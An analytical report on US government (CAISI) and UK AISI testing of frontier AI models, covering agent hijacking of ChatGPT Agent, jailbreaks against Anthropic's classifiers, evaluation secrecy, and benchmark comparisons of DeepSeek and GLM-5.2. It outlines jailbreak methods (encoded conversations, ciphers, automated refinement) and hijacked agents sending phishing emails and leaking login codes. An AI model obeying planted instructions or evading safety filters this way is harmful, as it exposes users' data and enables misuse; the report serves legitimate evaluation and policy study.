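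These flaws are a good argument for testing whole products. A security tester unfamiliar with hijacking might have classified them as two harmless bugs, as CAISI nearly did. Testing only whether the model obeys planted instructions would have missed the software flaws that made obedience so dangerous here.

A 50% success rate would be more than enough for an attacker who could try the attack on several users. But in its post, OpenAI does not give the number of attempts behind the figure or explain what the "certain circumstances" were, so it's hard to judge how many users an attacker could realistically have reached. It also mentions no real attack that used the flaws.

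CAISI had access to the product before its release but seems to have found the flaws only afterwards, when customers were already using it. Early access let the team start sooner, but it did not protect the first users. OpenAI likewise concludes from its work with the two governments that continuing collaborations can yield more than one-off evaluations before release.

OpenAI's post also describes a larger project and does not mention CAISI in connection with it. From May 2025, the UK AI Security Institute attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. By the end, the British testers could still find attacks that beat the full system, but finding them took sophisticated techniques and set off many of OpenAI's alarms. NIST gives CAISI more credit for these safeguards than OpenAI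 does. Its *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) attributes the improvements described in both companies' posts to CAISI's "research and evaluations", done in partnership with the British institute.

### Jailbreaks against Anthropic's filters

Anthropic published its own account, *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, on 12 September 2025, the same day as OpenAI. It concerns Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's system-level safeguard that tries to spot and block jailbreaks. CAISI and UK AISI tested several versions of the safeguard on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before their release, and continued testing afterwards.

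The testers found five types of weakness:

- Hidden instructions in the input could mislead early versions of the classifiers. Anthropic patched the flaws.
- A universal jailbreak, meaning one that works for many different forbidden requests, encoded the conversation in a way that the classifiers failed to detect. Anthropic rebuilt the architecture of its safeguards in response.
- Attackers could disguise individual requests with ciphers and similar tricks. Anthropic improved the detection of disguised content.
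- Further universal jailbreaks used disguises tailored to Anthropic's particular defenses. Anthropic made targeted changes to its filters.
- An automated system turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one by improving it step by step. When the post appeared, Anthropic was still using the result to strengthen its safeguards.

The rebuilding is the most significant of these changes. Anthropic could have blocked only the one jailbreak, but it decided that the underlying weakness would allow others like it. The automated system may matter more in the long run, though criminals could build similar ones. Unlike a fixed collection of attacks, it improves its own attacks and can produce new ones for each new version of a safeguard, with little work from experts.

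Anthropic gave the institutes versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, so they could develop an attack on an easy target and then refine it against harder ones. It also gave them documents on the safeguards' design and known weaknesses, and access to the scores that the classifiers assign. With these scores, testers can tell whether a small change has brought an attack closer to success, while an ordinary attacker sees only whether the system has blocked a request.

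For this reason, a jailbreak found by government testers does not show that an outsider would have found it. OpenAI makes the same point about the British tests of its safeguards. But secrets about a safeguard's design can leak, and patient attackers can work some of them out, so it is more prudent for a developer to test against attackers who know a lot.

Anthropic's post gives no success rates for the attacks, before or after the changes, and doesn't separate CAISI's findings from those of the British institute. It shows that the early safeguards had major flaws and that Anthropic took them seriously, but not how much stronger the later safeguards were. Md Raz, a doctoral student at New York University who studies AI and cybersecurity, told CyberScoop that commercial models seemed to be getting harder to jailbreak with each release. That is one researcher's impression, and any improvement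 may have nothing to do with the government tests.

### What companies disclosed in 2026

Developers usually release a new model with a "system card", a document that describes the model and how they tested it. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a powerful model, only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. The introductory section on external testing in that model's system card is less than a page long. Anthropic's account of its voluntary commitments lists CAISI as an outside evaluator, alongside the UK AI Security Institute and METR, a research organization that tests advanced models. A buyer can infer from the list that CAISI has tested some of the company's models, but not which ones or what it found.

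In August 2026, OpenAI promised to work with "relevant government agencies" and some AI safety organizations to test what its Astra model could do, but it did not name the agencies. Obvious candidates are CAISI and the NSA, which has a leading role under Executive Order 14409.

In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which was very good at cyberattacks, and relied on safeguards to keep ordinary users from misusing that ability. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that experts at the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak in only six hours. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that outside red-teamers had confirmed that the final version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. But the institute could not verify the final version itself.

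Transformer objects that the public had to take OpenAI's word for the repair, and that OpenAI would have been free to ignore the testers anyway. It does not argue that GPT-5.5 was dangerous. The same could happen in an American test. The version of o1 that the institutes examined in 2024 also lacked some of the released model's safeguards, and developers often change safeguards until shortly before release, partly because of what testers find. So a government test before release may be very useful to the developer and still leave customers uncertain about the product they get. A short retest of the final version would remove much of that uncertainty, if the company allowed one.

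### Is secrecy the price of access?

CAISI has completed "more than 40" evaluations under its agreements with developers, according to NIST's announcement of May 2026, which gives CAISI's most recent total. If the count began with the agreements of August 2024, that is about two evaluations a month, which is a lot for a small office. Some of the models were still unreleased, but the announcement doesn't give the number of evaluations that took place before release. It also doesn't break the total down by company or subject, or define an evaluation, which might be anything from a single set of questions to weeks of red-teaming.

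CAISI has published very little of this work. NIST's list of CAISI's news and publications contains no full assessment of an American model since those of 2024. Most of what the public knows about the tests of ChatGPT Agent and Anthropic's classifiers comes from the companies. NIST's notice of September 2025 has only two short paragraphs of general description, a third about its work with Britain, and a pointer to the companies' posts. The companies had fixed or were working on every weakness they described in those posts. They may have addressed every weakness the tests found, but they would also be less keen to write about any they had left alone.

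One of critics' two main complaints about this arrangement is that companies choose what to submit. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, although the two had worked together before. CAISI's agreements are also voluntary, so an American company could presumably refuse CAISI's tests too.

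The choice is not always entirely the company's, though. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until the US government had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the reason given as "Because they're American companies". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) notes that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the British institute. A company may find it harder to refuse its own government, which buys its products and can restrict their export, than a foreign one. That would make CAISI's access more secure than its agreements suggest, but only while the White House wants CAISI to have it.

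The other complaint is about publication. The obvious reply is that the testers have to offer confidentiality to get access. Anthropic gave the government unprotected models, documents about known vulnerabilities and a live view of its classifiers' scores, which would have been foolish if the testers might publish them. Companies can also stop cooperating at any time, so if CAISI embarrassed them, it might soon have no models to test.

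This is a strong argument for keeping some things secret. Details of a working attack would help criminals, at least until the developer fixed the flaw, and details of a safeguard's design might help them for longer. But the argument doesn't justify secrecy about which models CAISI has tested, for how long, whether the safeguards were on, and whether anyone checked the final version. A public record of these facts would reveal no attacks and hardly any trade secrets. Companies would resist it, perhaps because it might embarrass any that had given CAISI only a few days, but customers would have good reason to want the information.

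The record since 2024 also suggests that companies would accept CAISI publishing more than it does now. In November 2024, the American institute reported that Sonnet's safeguards had performed poorly, and Anthropic later gave it deeper access. OpenAI also kept cooperating after the report on o1, the fullest technical report on an American model, but the findings were mild, so this is weaker evidence of what the company would tolerate.

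Publishing test results also lets outsiders find errors. NIST's summary of the o1 tests gives the model's score on one group of British cyber tasks as 36%, against 46% for the best comparison model. In the technical report, both scores are 46%. The discrepancy is minor, but outsiders couldn't have noticed it if the institutes had published only the summary. When CAISI publishes neither a summary nor a report, outsiders can't find larger errors either.

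The government is responsible for some of the secrecy. The May 2026 agreements support classified testing, and the government would decide whether to release those results. In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Gizmodo. In August, the White House decided to show its framework for testing advanced models only to the participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), leaving researchers and allied governments to guess how it works. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

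Tech Policy Press objected to the White House's plans for such reviews before they were final, arguing that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight and that a group which designs the process together with the companies under review is not independent. The first objection also applies to CAISI's agreements, although "without consequences" is a little too harsh. CAISI's work led to the repair of ChatGPT Agent within a day and contributed to a redesign of Anthropic's safeguards, but both changes depended on the companies wanting to fix the problem. The arrangement provides no way to deal with a company that disagrees with CAISI about whether a flaw is serious, or that thinks a repair would cost too much.

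There is some support for more openness. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept the outputs of AI on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". Senator Ted Budd made a more commercial case in a June letter to the administration, writing that more high-quality research by CAISI would strengthen the American market for developers of models and benchmarks (*CAISI Letter*, 2026). Those developers would presumably need access to the research to benefit from it. So far, CAISI has published much more about Chinese models, which it can test and write about without risking its access to any developer's laboratory.

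## The DeepSeek evaluations of 2025 and 2026

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, publishes the parameters of its models, so CAISI could test them without an agreement. The company had startled the technology industry in January 2025 with R1, a model that performed well despite low training costs. On 30 September 2025 CAISI published a 69-page comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones. It was the first comprehensive assessment of this kind by a government agency, according to Axios's *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). In May 2026 CAISI published a shorter evaluation of a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro.

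### What the 2025 figures compare

CAISI tested R1, a May 2025 update called R1-0528, and the newer V3.1. Its American reference models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4, of which only gpt-oss is open-weight. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some private, and 13 of them measured performance. In the announcement, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the summary is that DeepSeek lags in "performance, cost, security and adoption". The headline figures behind that summary compare quite different things:

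| Part of the evaluation | DeepSeek side | Other side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | V3.1 | Best US model | US model solves over 20% more software and cyber tasks |
| Cost | V3.1 | GPT-5-mini | US model costs 35% less on average |
| Agent hijacking | R1-0528 | US frontier models | DeepSeek agents 12 times more likely to obey the attacker |
| Jailbreaks | R1-0528 | US reference models | 94% of malicious requests answered, against 8% |
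| Political narratives | DeepSeek models | US reference models | Four times as many misleading Party narratives |
| Adoption | Downloads in September 2025 | Downloads in January 2025 | Up nearly 1,000% |

CAISI used DeepSeek's most capable model, V3.1, for the capability row and its most secure model, R1-0528, for the two security rows. This makes DeepSeek look better than any one of its models would, because someone who chooses V3.1 for its abilities doesn't get R1-0528's limited resistance to attack.

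### Capability

"Over 20% more tasks" is a relative figure. CAISI's December 2025 evaluation of another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, lists the earlier models' scores on eight of the benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix faults in real software, Opus 4 solved 66.7% of the tasks and V3.1 solved 54.8%. The gap is 12 percentage points, which means Opus 4 solved 22% more tasks. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, GPT-5 scored 73.5% and V3.1 scored 40%, so GPT-5 solved about 84% more.

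Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) reports that American models generally outperform DeepSeek's by 20% to 80%. That range fits the results in software and hacking but not in the other subjects. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, the best American model scored 90.2% and DeepSeek's V3.1 scored 89.0%.

GPT-5 beat V3.1 on all eight benchmarks, and the finding that the best American model was ahead seems sound. CAISI later found three cases in which GPT-5 had solved a Cybench challenge by looking up the answer online, and it found no such cases for R1 or R1-0528. But three cases are too few to explain a gap of more than 30 points.

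The choice of comparison models matters more. V3.1 scored higher than Opus 4 on three of the eight benchmarks. It scored higher than gpt-oss, the American open-weight model, on six and trailed it only on the two hacking tests. A company that wanted to run a model on its own computers could not have chosen GPT-5 or Opus 4. Of the two models it could have downloaded, V3.1 was better for many purposes.

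Eric Hartford, who makes uncensored open models, called the evaluation a "political hit piece". In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford objects that CAISI did not compare DeepSeek with other open models. That is wrong, because the comparison included gpt-oss, but it did leave out Meta's Llama and the French company Mistral's models, as Hartford says. Hartford also complains that nobody outside can check private benchmarks. This is a fair objection to any result that depends on them, but the capability finding doesn't, because SWE-bench Verified, MMLU-Pro and the mathematics contests are all public.

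CAISI's results were soon out of date. DeepSeek released an experimental version of its next model, V3.2, the same week CAISI published them. DeepSeek's scores on SWE-bench Verified had already risen from 25.4% for R1 to 54.8% for V3.1 within a year.

### Cost

CAISI measured the cost of completing a task, whereas developers list a price per token, the fragment of text by which they bill. A model with cheap tokens can still be expensive if it uses many of them. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) explains that CAISI's figure includes retries and tool calls. Hartford dismisses the finding, wrongly describing it as an unexplained claim about cost per token.

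However, this finding compares only two models, V3.1 and GPT-5-mini, which CAISI paired because they performed at a similar level, as Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* describes. NIST generalized the result in its heading, "DeepSeek models cost more to use than comparable U.S. models". Some of the press distorted it further. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* reports that DeepSeek costs 35% more, but if GPT-5-mini costs 65 cents where V3.1 costs a dollar, V3.1 costs about 54% more.

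In *Two Loops*, a paper for another US government body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Luong (2026) writes that Chinese laboratories charge far less than their competitors for high-end products. Both this and CAISI's cost finding can be true, because CAISI used GPT-5-mini for its comparison, which was OpenAI's small, cheap model and not its high-end one.

### Hijacking and jailbreaks

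CAISI ran the hijacking tests in AgentDojo, the simulated workplace it had used in its experiments on Claude. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

The ratio of 12 to 1 is hard to interpret without the underlying rates. It could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%, and a small change in the lower rate can change the ratio a lot. Results for particular attack goals are more informative. R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models, according to Ticong. Daily Security Review reports that V3.1 produced phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts, while the leading American model produced none.

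DeepSeek was clearly worse than the American models in this comparison, but those models came only from OpenAI and Anthropic. In Gray Swan's public competition, these two companies' models were the hardest to hijack, and attacks succeeded more often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro than against DeepSeek's V3.1. If CAISI had included Gemini, the ratio would probably have been much smaller. In a later post, CAISI called DeepSeek's models more vulnerable than "leading" American ones, which fits these results. The tests don't support the broader claim that Chinese agents are easy to hijack and American ones are not.

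The jailbreak result has more independent support. FM magazine's *DeepSeek use comes with significant security risks, research finds* reports that in early 2025, researchers from the technology company Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania attacked R1 with an automated method, and the model failed to block a single harmful prompt. Even Hartford accepts that DeepSeek's models are easier to jailbreak, and attributes this to less spending on safety training. That explanation is plausible. The Chinese company Huawei and Zhejiang University have since made a modified R1 that they say blocks nearly all common threats. If so, the weakness came from how DeepSeek trained the model and is not a permanent feature of Chinese AI.

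Part of the gap between 94% and 8% could reflect filters added by hosted services rather than differences between the models themselves. CAISI ran DeepSeek's downloaded weights on its own machines, without any filters that a hosted service might add. GPT-5 and Opus 4 cannot be downloaded, so CAISI must have reached them through a hosted service, where some filters may have been active.

NIST addresses its warning partly to application developers, and testing the bare model is right for them because a developer who downloads V3.1 gets no filters with it. Testing the weights also separates the model's behavior from that of the service around it. The 94% might be too pessimistic for people who use DeepSeek's own app, which may have filters. The weakness in the models seems to have lasted, though. In *Security Stress Test*, the safety research organization FAR.AI reports that an old jailbreak,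 shared on social media for V3.2, worked unchanged on V4 Pro.

Hartford also accuses NIST of blurring the risks of using DeepSeek's app, which sends data to servers in China, with those of running the weights locally, which sends data to no one. Hartford invites readers to run the model and watch their network traffic to confirm that no data leaves the machine. The distinction is important, and Hartford is right that CAISI reported no backdoor or spyware. But the experiment would miss the problem that CAISI did report, because it would show up in network traffic only during an attack. An agent that runs on local weights and has access to email can still obey a stranger's planted instruction and send the user's files away.

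The 94% figure hardly matters for a determined criminal, who can use further training to weaken the refusals of any open-weight model, including gpt-oss. It matters more to a business that offers customers a model and doesn't want it to help the occasional malicious one. Hartford advises such businesses to test any model and add their own filters. According to Daily Security Review, CAISI recommends something similar.

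### Political narratives

CAISI built its own test for Chinese government influence on a model's answers because no standard one existed. CAISI asked models 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, in English and in Chinese, and checked the answers for inaccurate or misleading claims that the Chinese Communist Party promotes.

The absolute numbers are smaller than "four times as many" suggests. Ticong gives V3.1's rate as 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, against 2% to 3% for the American models. V3.1's rate is therefore about four times theirs in Chinese, but roughly double in English. CAISI later defined its score as the average share of the Party's talking points that a model's answers agree with. On a larger set of questions in December 2025, R1-0528 scored about 26% in Chinese, though CAISI warns that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

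China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) reports the same tendency. It cites data from the nonprofit SpeechMap.ai in which R1-0528 was the most strictly controlled model DeepSeek had released up to then. CAISI also called R1-0528 the most censored Chinese model it had tested. The same model resisted attackers better than DeepSeek's other models.

Hartford replies that a model trained on Chinese data will naturally reflect Chinese views, that this is not a security vulnerability, and that CAISI did not test American models for American bias. The last point is the best one, because the test can only detect the Party's claims. American models' low scores therefore don't show that they are neutral about, for example, American foreign policy. The design is unbalanced because CAISI's mandate is to look for malign influence only in adversaries' systems.

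The finding still holds for DeepSeek, and it affects people who build on these models. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* describes tests in which developers struggled to remove the official guidance from Chinese models. Developers can block harmful requests with an outside filter, but they can't easily use one to restore facts the model leaves out.

### Adoption and the reception in Washington

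A rise of nearly 1,000% means downloads grew about elevenfold. That growth is measured from January 2025, the month of R1's release, when few people outside the field had heard of DeepSeek. CAISI had better evidence of actual use from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes users' requests to competing models. V3.1 received 97.5 million queries there in its first four weeks, about 25% more than the American open-weight model that CAISI used as a baseline. This seems to conflict with NIST's summary that DeepSeek lags in adoption. But CAISI's figures for Kimi K2 Thinking imply that people downloaded gpt-oss more than twice as often as R1 in the month after each came out.

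Download counts are a poor guide to who uses a model or for what. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), urges policymakers to rely on a detailed understanding of how models are actually deployed. The brief also places DeepSeek in the context of other Chinese developers. According to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, and American developers for 15.8%. The article also reports that Alibaba's Qwen, rather than DeepSeek, overtook Meta's Llama as the most downloaded model family.

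Lutnick said it was clear "that American AI dominates" and that the evaluation showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI was more cautious. As MeriTalk points out, it called the results preliminary and its measurements methodologically limited, and wrote that including a model was not a claim of its "superiority over any other model on any specific task or in general".

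Lutnick's conclusion about foreign AI as a whole goes well beyond the tests, which covered only three models from one Chinese company. They don't show, for example, whether a French model would be easier or harder to hijack than Opus 4. His tone also made it easier for critics like Hartford to dismiss the measurements along with his message, although most of the measurements hold up.

Representative Darin LaHood welcomed the findings, telling Axios he hoped they would win more support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. Divyansh Kaushik of Beacon Global Strategies, a consultancy, called the spread of Chinese models "Huawei on steroids", referring to the Chinese company whose telecoms equipment the United States has paid to remove from its networks.

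### DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI tested V4 Pro in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May, this time without a quotation from Lutnick celebrating the results. CAISI (2026) found that V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated and that it lagged behind the American frontier by about eight months. It performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

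In 2025 CAISI had compared models one benchmark at a time and had not estimated a lag in months. For V4 Pro, it used a statistical model to combine results from 16 benchmarks and 35 models into capability scores. V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each 200-point increase triples the odds of solving a given task, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

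DeepSeek's technical report gives a more flattering picture. By its figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI's scores on nine benchmarks, in percent, show where the disagreement comes from:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78 | 60 | 44 | 41 |
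| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract reasoning) | 79 | 63 | 46 | no result |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 81 | 79 | 74 | 73 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96 | 91 | 90 | 87 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 97 | 90 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 96 | 93 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99 | 94 | 96 | 92 |

On the six benchmarks at the bottom, V4 Pro is close to Opus 4.6 or ahead of it, much as DeepSeek claims. It is 14 to 17 points behind on the three at the top, none of which appears in DeepSeek's report. One possible reason is that DeepSeek trained its model on material resembling the well-known tests. Another is that the mathematics contests have become too easy to separate good models from very good ones. V4 Pro may also be weaker at hacking, long programming jobs and unfamiliar puzzles. CAISI's data isn't enough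 to tell which of these matters most.

CAISI says it committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, which would have kept it from choosing benchmarks because DeepSeek scored badly on them. It built two of the three on which DeepSeek did badly, and had not yet published a full description of PortBench. V4 Pro's score on the hacking benchmark is also an estimate from a subset of the challenges. But ARC-AGI-2 comes from an independent foundation, and UK AISI found a similar lag. It reported that V4 Pro got less far in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not at the frontier in hacking.

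The eight-month figure depends partly on how CAISI weights the subjects. It gives five areas equal weight, and two of them, hacking and abstract reasoning, have only one benchmark each among these nine. V4 Pro did worst on those two benchmarks and on PortBench, which makes up half of software engineering, so its three worst results carry half the total weight. This weighting is defensible for an office concerned with cyberattacks, but someone who wanted a model for mathematics would see hardly any lag.

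To guard against the objection that it had run the model badly, CAISI also used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the company's own GPQA-Diamond result before relying on the other results.

Unlike in 2025, the cost comparison favored DeepSeek. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model it found that was neither significantly weaker on public benchmarks nor significantly more expensive per token. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks that CAISI could compare, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more. DeepSeek charged $1.74 per million tokens of new input, more than twice OpenAI's $0.75, but it charged about a fifth as much as OpenAI for input that its servers had already stored, and less for output. Agents reread the same text at every step, so a low price for stored input can make them much cheaper to run.

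These are the developers' prices. A company that runs V4 Pro on its own hardware pays for the hardware instead, and might spend more or less. CAISI also counted only tasks that both models solved, which leaves out money spent on failed attempts.

The V4 Pro evaluation has no tests of hijacking, jailbreaks or political narratives, so it doesn't show whether DeepSeek had fixed the weaknesses found in 2025. FAR.AI's results suggest it had not fixed the jailbreaks. DeepSeek later paid for an outside safety evaluation of an August version, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). According to Concordia AI, DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings, and the two agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the results.

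### Comparison in one direction

The AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of advanced Chinese models, but there is no matching instruction for American ones. The V4 Pro evaluation is good evidence that this difference does not dictate the results, because CAISI reported that the Chinese model was usually cheaper than its closest American rival. Seven months earlier, the Commerce Secretary had celebrated the opposite. The finding was also commercially awkward. By July 2026 Chinese models handled roughly 60% of the tokens that American companies used on OpenRouter, up from less than 10% a year earlier, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026). In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) named cost as one of the main reasons Chinese models were spreading and concluded that the United States had no competitive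 open-weight alternative.

The instruction limits what the public can learn. Both evaluations include American models only as reference points, so CAISI chose strong or comparable ones. MeriTalk noted that the 2025 evaluation left out Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, although Grok had produced misinformation and hateful language. Google's models were absent too. The hijacking figures therefore don't help a buyer choose between DeepSeek and Gemini. They are also no help in choosing between two American models, because the headline security results combine the American models into a single number.

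CAISI could report the security of each American reference model separately with little extra work, since it has to run the tests anyway. A more likely obstacle is that it depends on the models' developers for early access to their next models.

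## The assessment of GLM-5.2

Z.ai, a Beijing company founded in 2019 as Zhipu AI, released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. Early reports described it as equal to the best American models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reported that the model rivaled Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as an agent at roughly half the cost. The article also reported that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found it on par with leading American models at investigating attacks and finding software flaws.

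CAISI (2026) finished its own tests on 8 July and published the results on 17 July, with a more modest verdict. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, but its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In hacking, it was similar to Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Its resistance to hijacking and misuse was mixed.

CAISI's full report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), is only 21 pages long, but it covers hijacking and misuse, which CAISI had left out of its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. It also describes the methods in enough detail for a reader to follow the assessment from downloading the model to reaching the conclusions.

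### Running the model

As with DeepSeek's models, CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers, without any filters that a hosted service might add. CAISI warns that testing the model through such a service might give different results, especially for security and safeguards.

GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters. Z.ai's project page, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, offers the model in two versions, one storing each parameter in 16 bits and the other in 8. Rounding the parameters to 8 bits cuts the memory needed from about 1,500 gigabytes to 750, but it can make a model slightly worse. CAISI ran the 8-bit version because Z.ai seems to serve that one to its own customers.

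CAISI also used the settings that Z.ai recommends, with the model's reasoning at its maximum. For the mathematics tests, it added a prompt from Z.ai specifying how to format answers. Scores were 5% to 10% lower without the prompt. That difference is larger than the gap between most leading models on these tests, so a tester who left out the prompt could have ranked GLM-5.2 well below models that it equals.

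CAISI then checked its setup, as it had for DeepSeek V4 Pro, by reproducing the developer's own results, this time on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond and on AIME 2026, a mathematics contest. Scores lower than Z.ai's might have been due to a faulty installation or the 8-bit rounding. The scores matched, which makes it hard to argue that CAISI ran a damaged copy. But both tests use short-answer questions, so they are a weaker check on the setup for agent tasks, in which the model takes many steps and the software around it matters much more. Because GLM-5.2 had its worst results on agent tasks, reproducing one of Z.ai's agent scores as well would have been more convincing.

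For the agent tasks, CAISI gave every model the same standard agent software and a fixed budget of "weighted tokens". Each token the model writes counts as one. Each distinct token it reads counts as 0.23, plus 0.02 every time the model reads it, including the first. An agent that writes 50,000 tokens and reads 100,000 distinct ones, rereading them until its total input reaches two million, would use 50,000 + 23,000 + 40,000 = 113,000 weighted tokens. The budget was one million for the hardest programming and hacking tasks and 500,000 for software repair.

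### The capability score

CAISI combines its benchmarks into a capability score using item response theory, a method from school examinations. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). This probability is one half when ability equals difficulty, and it approaches one as ability rises further above difficulty and zero as it falls further below.

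Under this formula, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) equal e^(θ − δ), so adding a fixed amount to a model's ability multiplies its odds on every task by the same factor. CAISI scales ability so that an extra 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, as in chess ratings. If a model has a 50% chance of success on a task, its odds are 1. A model 200 points higher has odds of √10, or about 3.2, which is a 76% chance, and a model 400 points higher has odds of 10, which is a 91% chance.

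The same 400 points make less difference on very easy tasks. They raise a 10% chance of success to 53%, but a 90% chance only to 99%. Contests on which every leading model gets a nearly perfect score therefore can't separate the models well, however many such contests CAISI includes.

Nobody knows the abilities or difficulties beforehand, so a computer searches for the values that best fit all the results at once. A task that most models fail ends up with a high difficulty. With this method, CAISI doesn't have to run every model on every test. Once it has estimated how hard the tasks are, it can estimate a model's score from some of them, as it did for DeepSeek V4 Pro on one hacking benchmark. For GLM-5.2, the overall fit covered 35 models and 15 benchmarks, including six older ones that connect new models with their predecessors. CAISI made a separate fit for hacking alone.

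*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), a NIST publication, recommends explicit statistical models in AI benchmarking partly because they yield estimates of task difficulty. CAISI chose the version with one parameter per task because it is simple and predicts results well, but it makes some strong assumptions. The formula doesn't allow for guessing, although GPQA-Diamond is multiple-choice. It also treats every task as equally good at distinguishing strong models from weak ones, so a badly worded question counts as much as a good one. It was designed for answers that are either right or wrong, but two of CAISI's most important benchmarks give partial credit, and CAISI doesn't explain how it handles partial scores when fitting the formula.

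The most important assumption is that a model has only one ability. If that were true, the ratio between two models' odds of success would be the same for a chemistry question as for a browser exploit. A rough calculation from CAISI's table, treating all tasks in a benchmark as equally hard, gives very different ratios. GLM-5.2 trails Anthropic's Mythos Preview by the equivalent of about 300 points in rewriting programs and 275 in building exploits, but by only 35 on GPQA-Diamond, and it is ahead in one mathematics contest. Chance explains some of this variation, particularly in mathematics, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

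Tests by other organizations found the same unevenness in GLM-5.2's hacking ability. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), by the security company Irregular, placed the model's overall ability in a similar range to that of GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, which agrees well with CAISI's assessment. Irregular also found that GLM-5.2 was technically strong on short, bounded tasks but solved none of the challenges that required a long chain of dependent steps, on which the older American models did better. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AISI reported that GLM-5.2 equaled Opus 4.6 on 70 short tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 in simulated attacks on whole networks. In the 32-step attack on a company network, it matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

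These details are more informative than a single score about whether GLM-5.2 could carry out a whole attack by itself, because two models with similar scores may not be able to do the same things.

The choice of tests also affects the result. CAISI's benchmarks for GLM-5.2 did not include ARC-AGI-2, the set of abstract puzzles on which DeepSeek V4 Pro had done badly in May, but did include a new hacking benchmark. The eight-month lag that CAISI gave for DeepSeek and the six months implied for GLM-5.2 therefore come from somewhat different tests, which might explain part of the apparent narrowing. However, the British institute, using its own tests, also found that open-weight models were catching up in hacking. It put their lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

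### How far behind the American models?

CAISI's table gives the percentage each model scored on nine benchmarks:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
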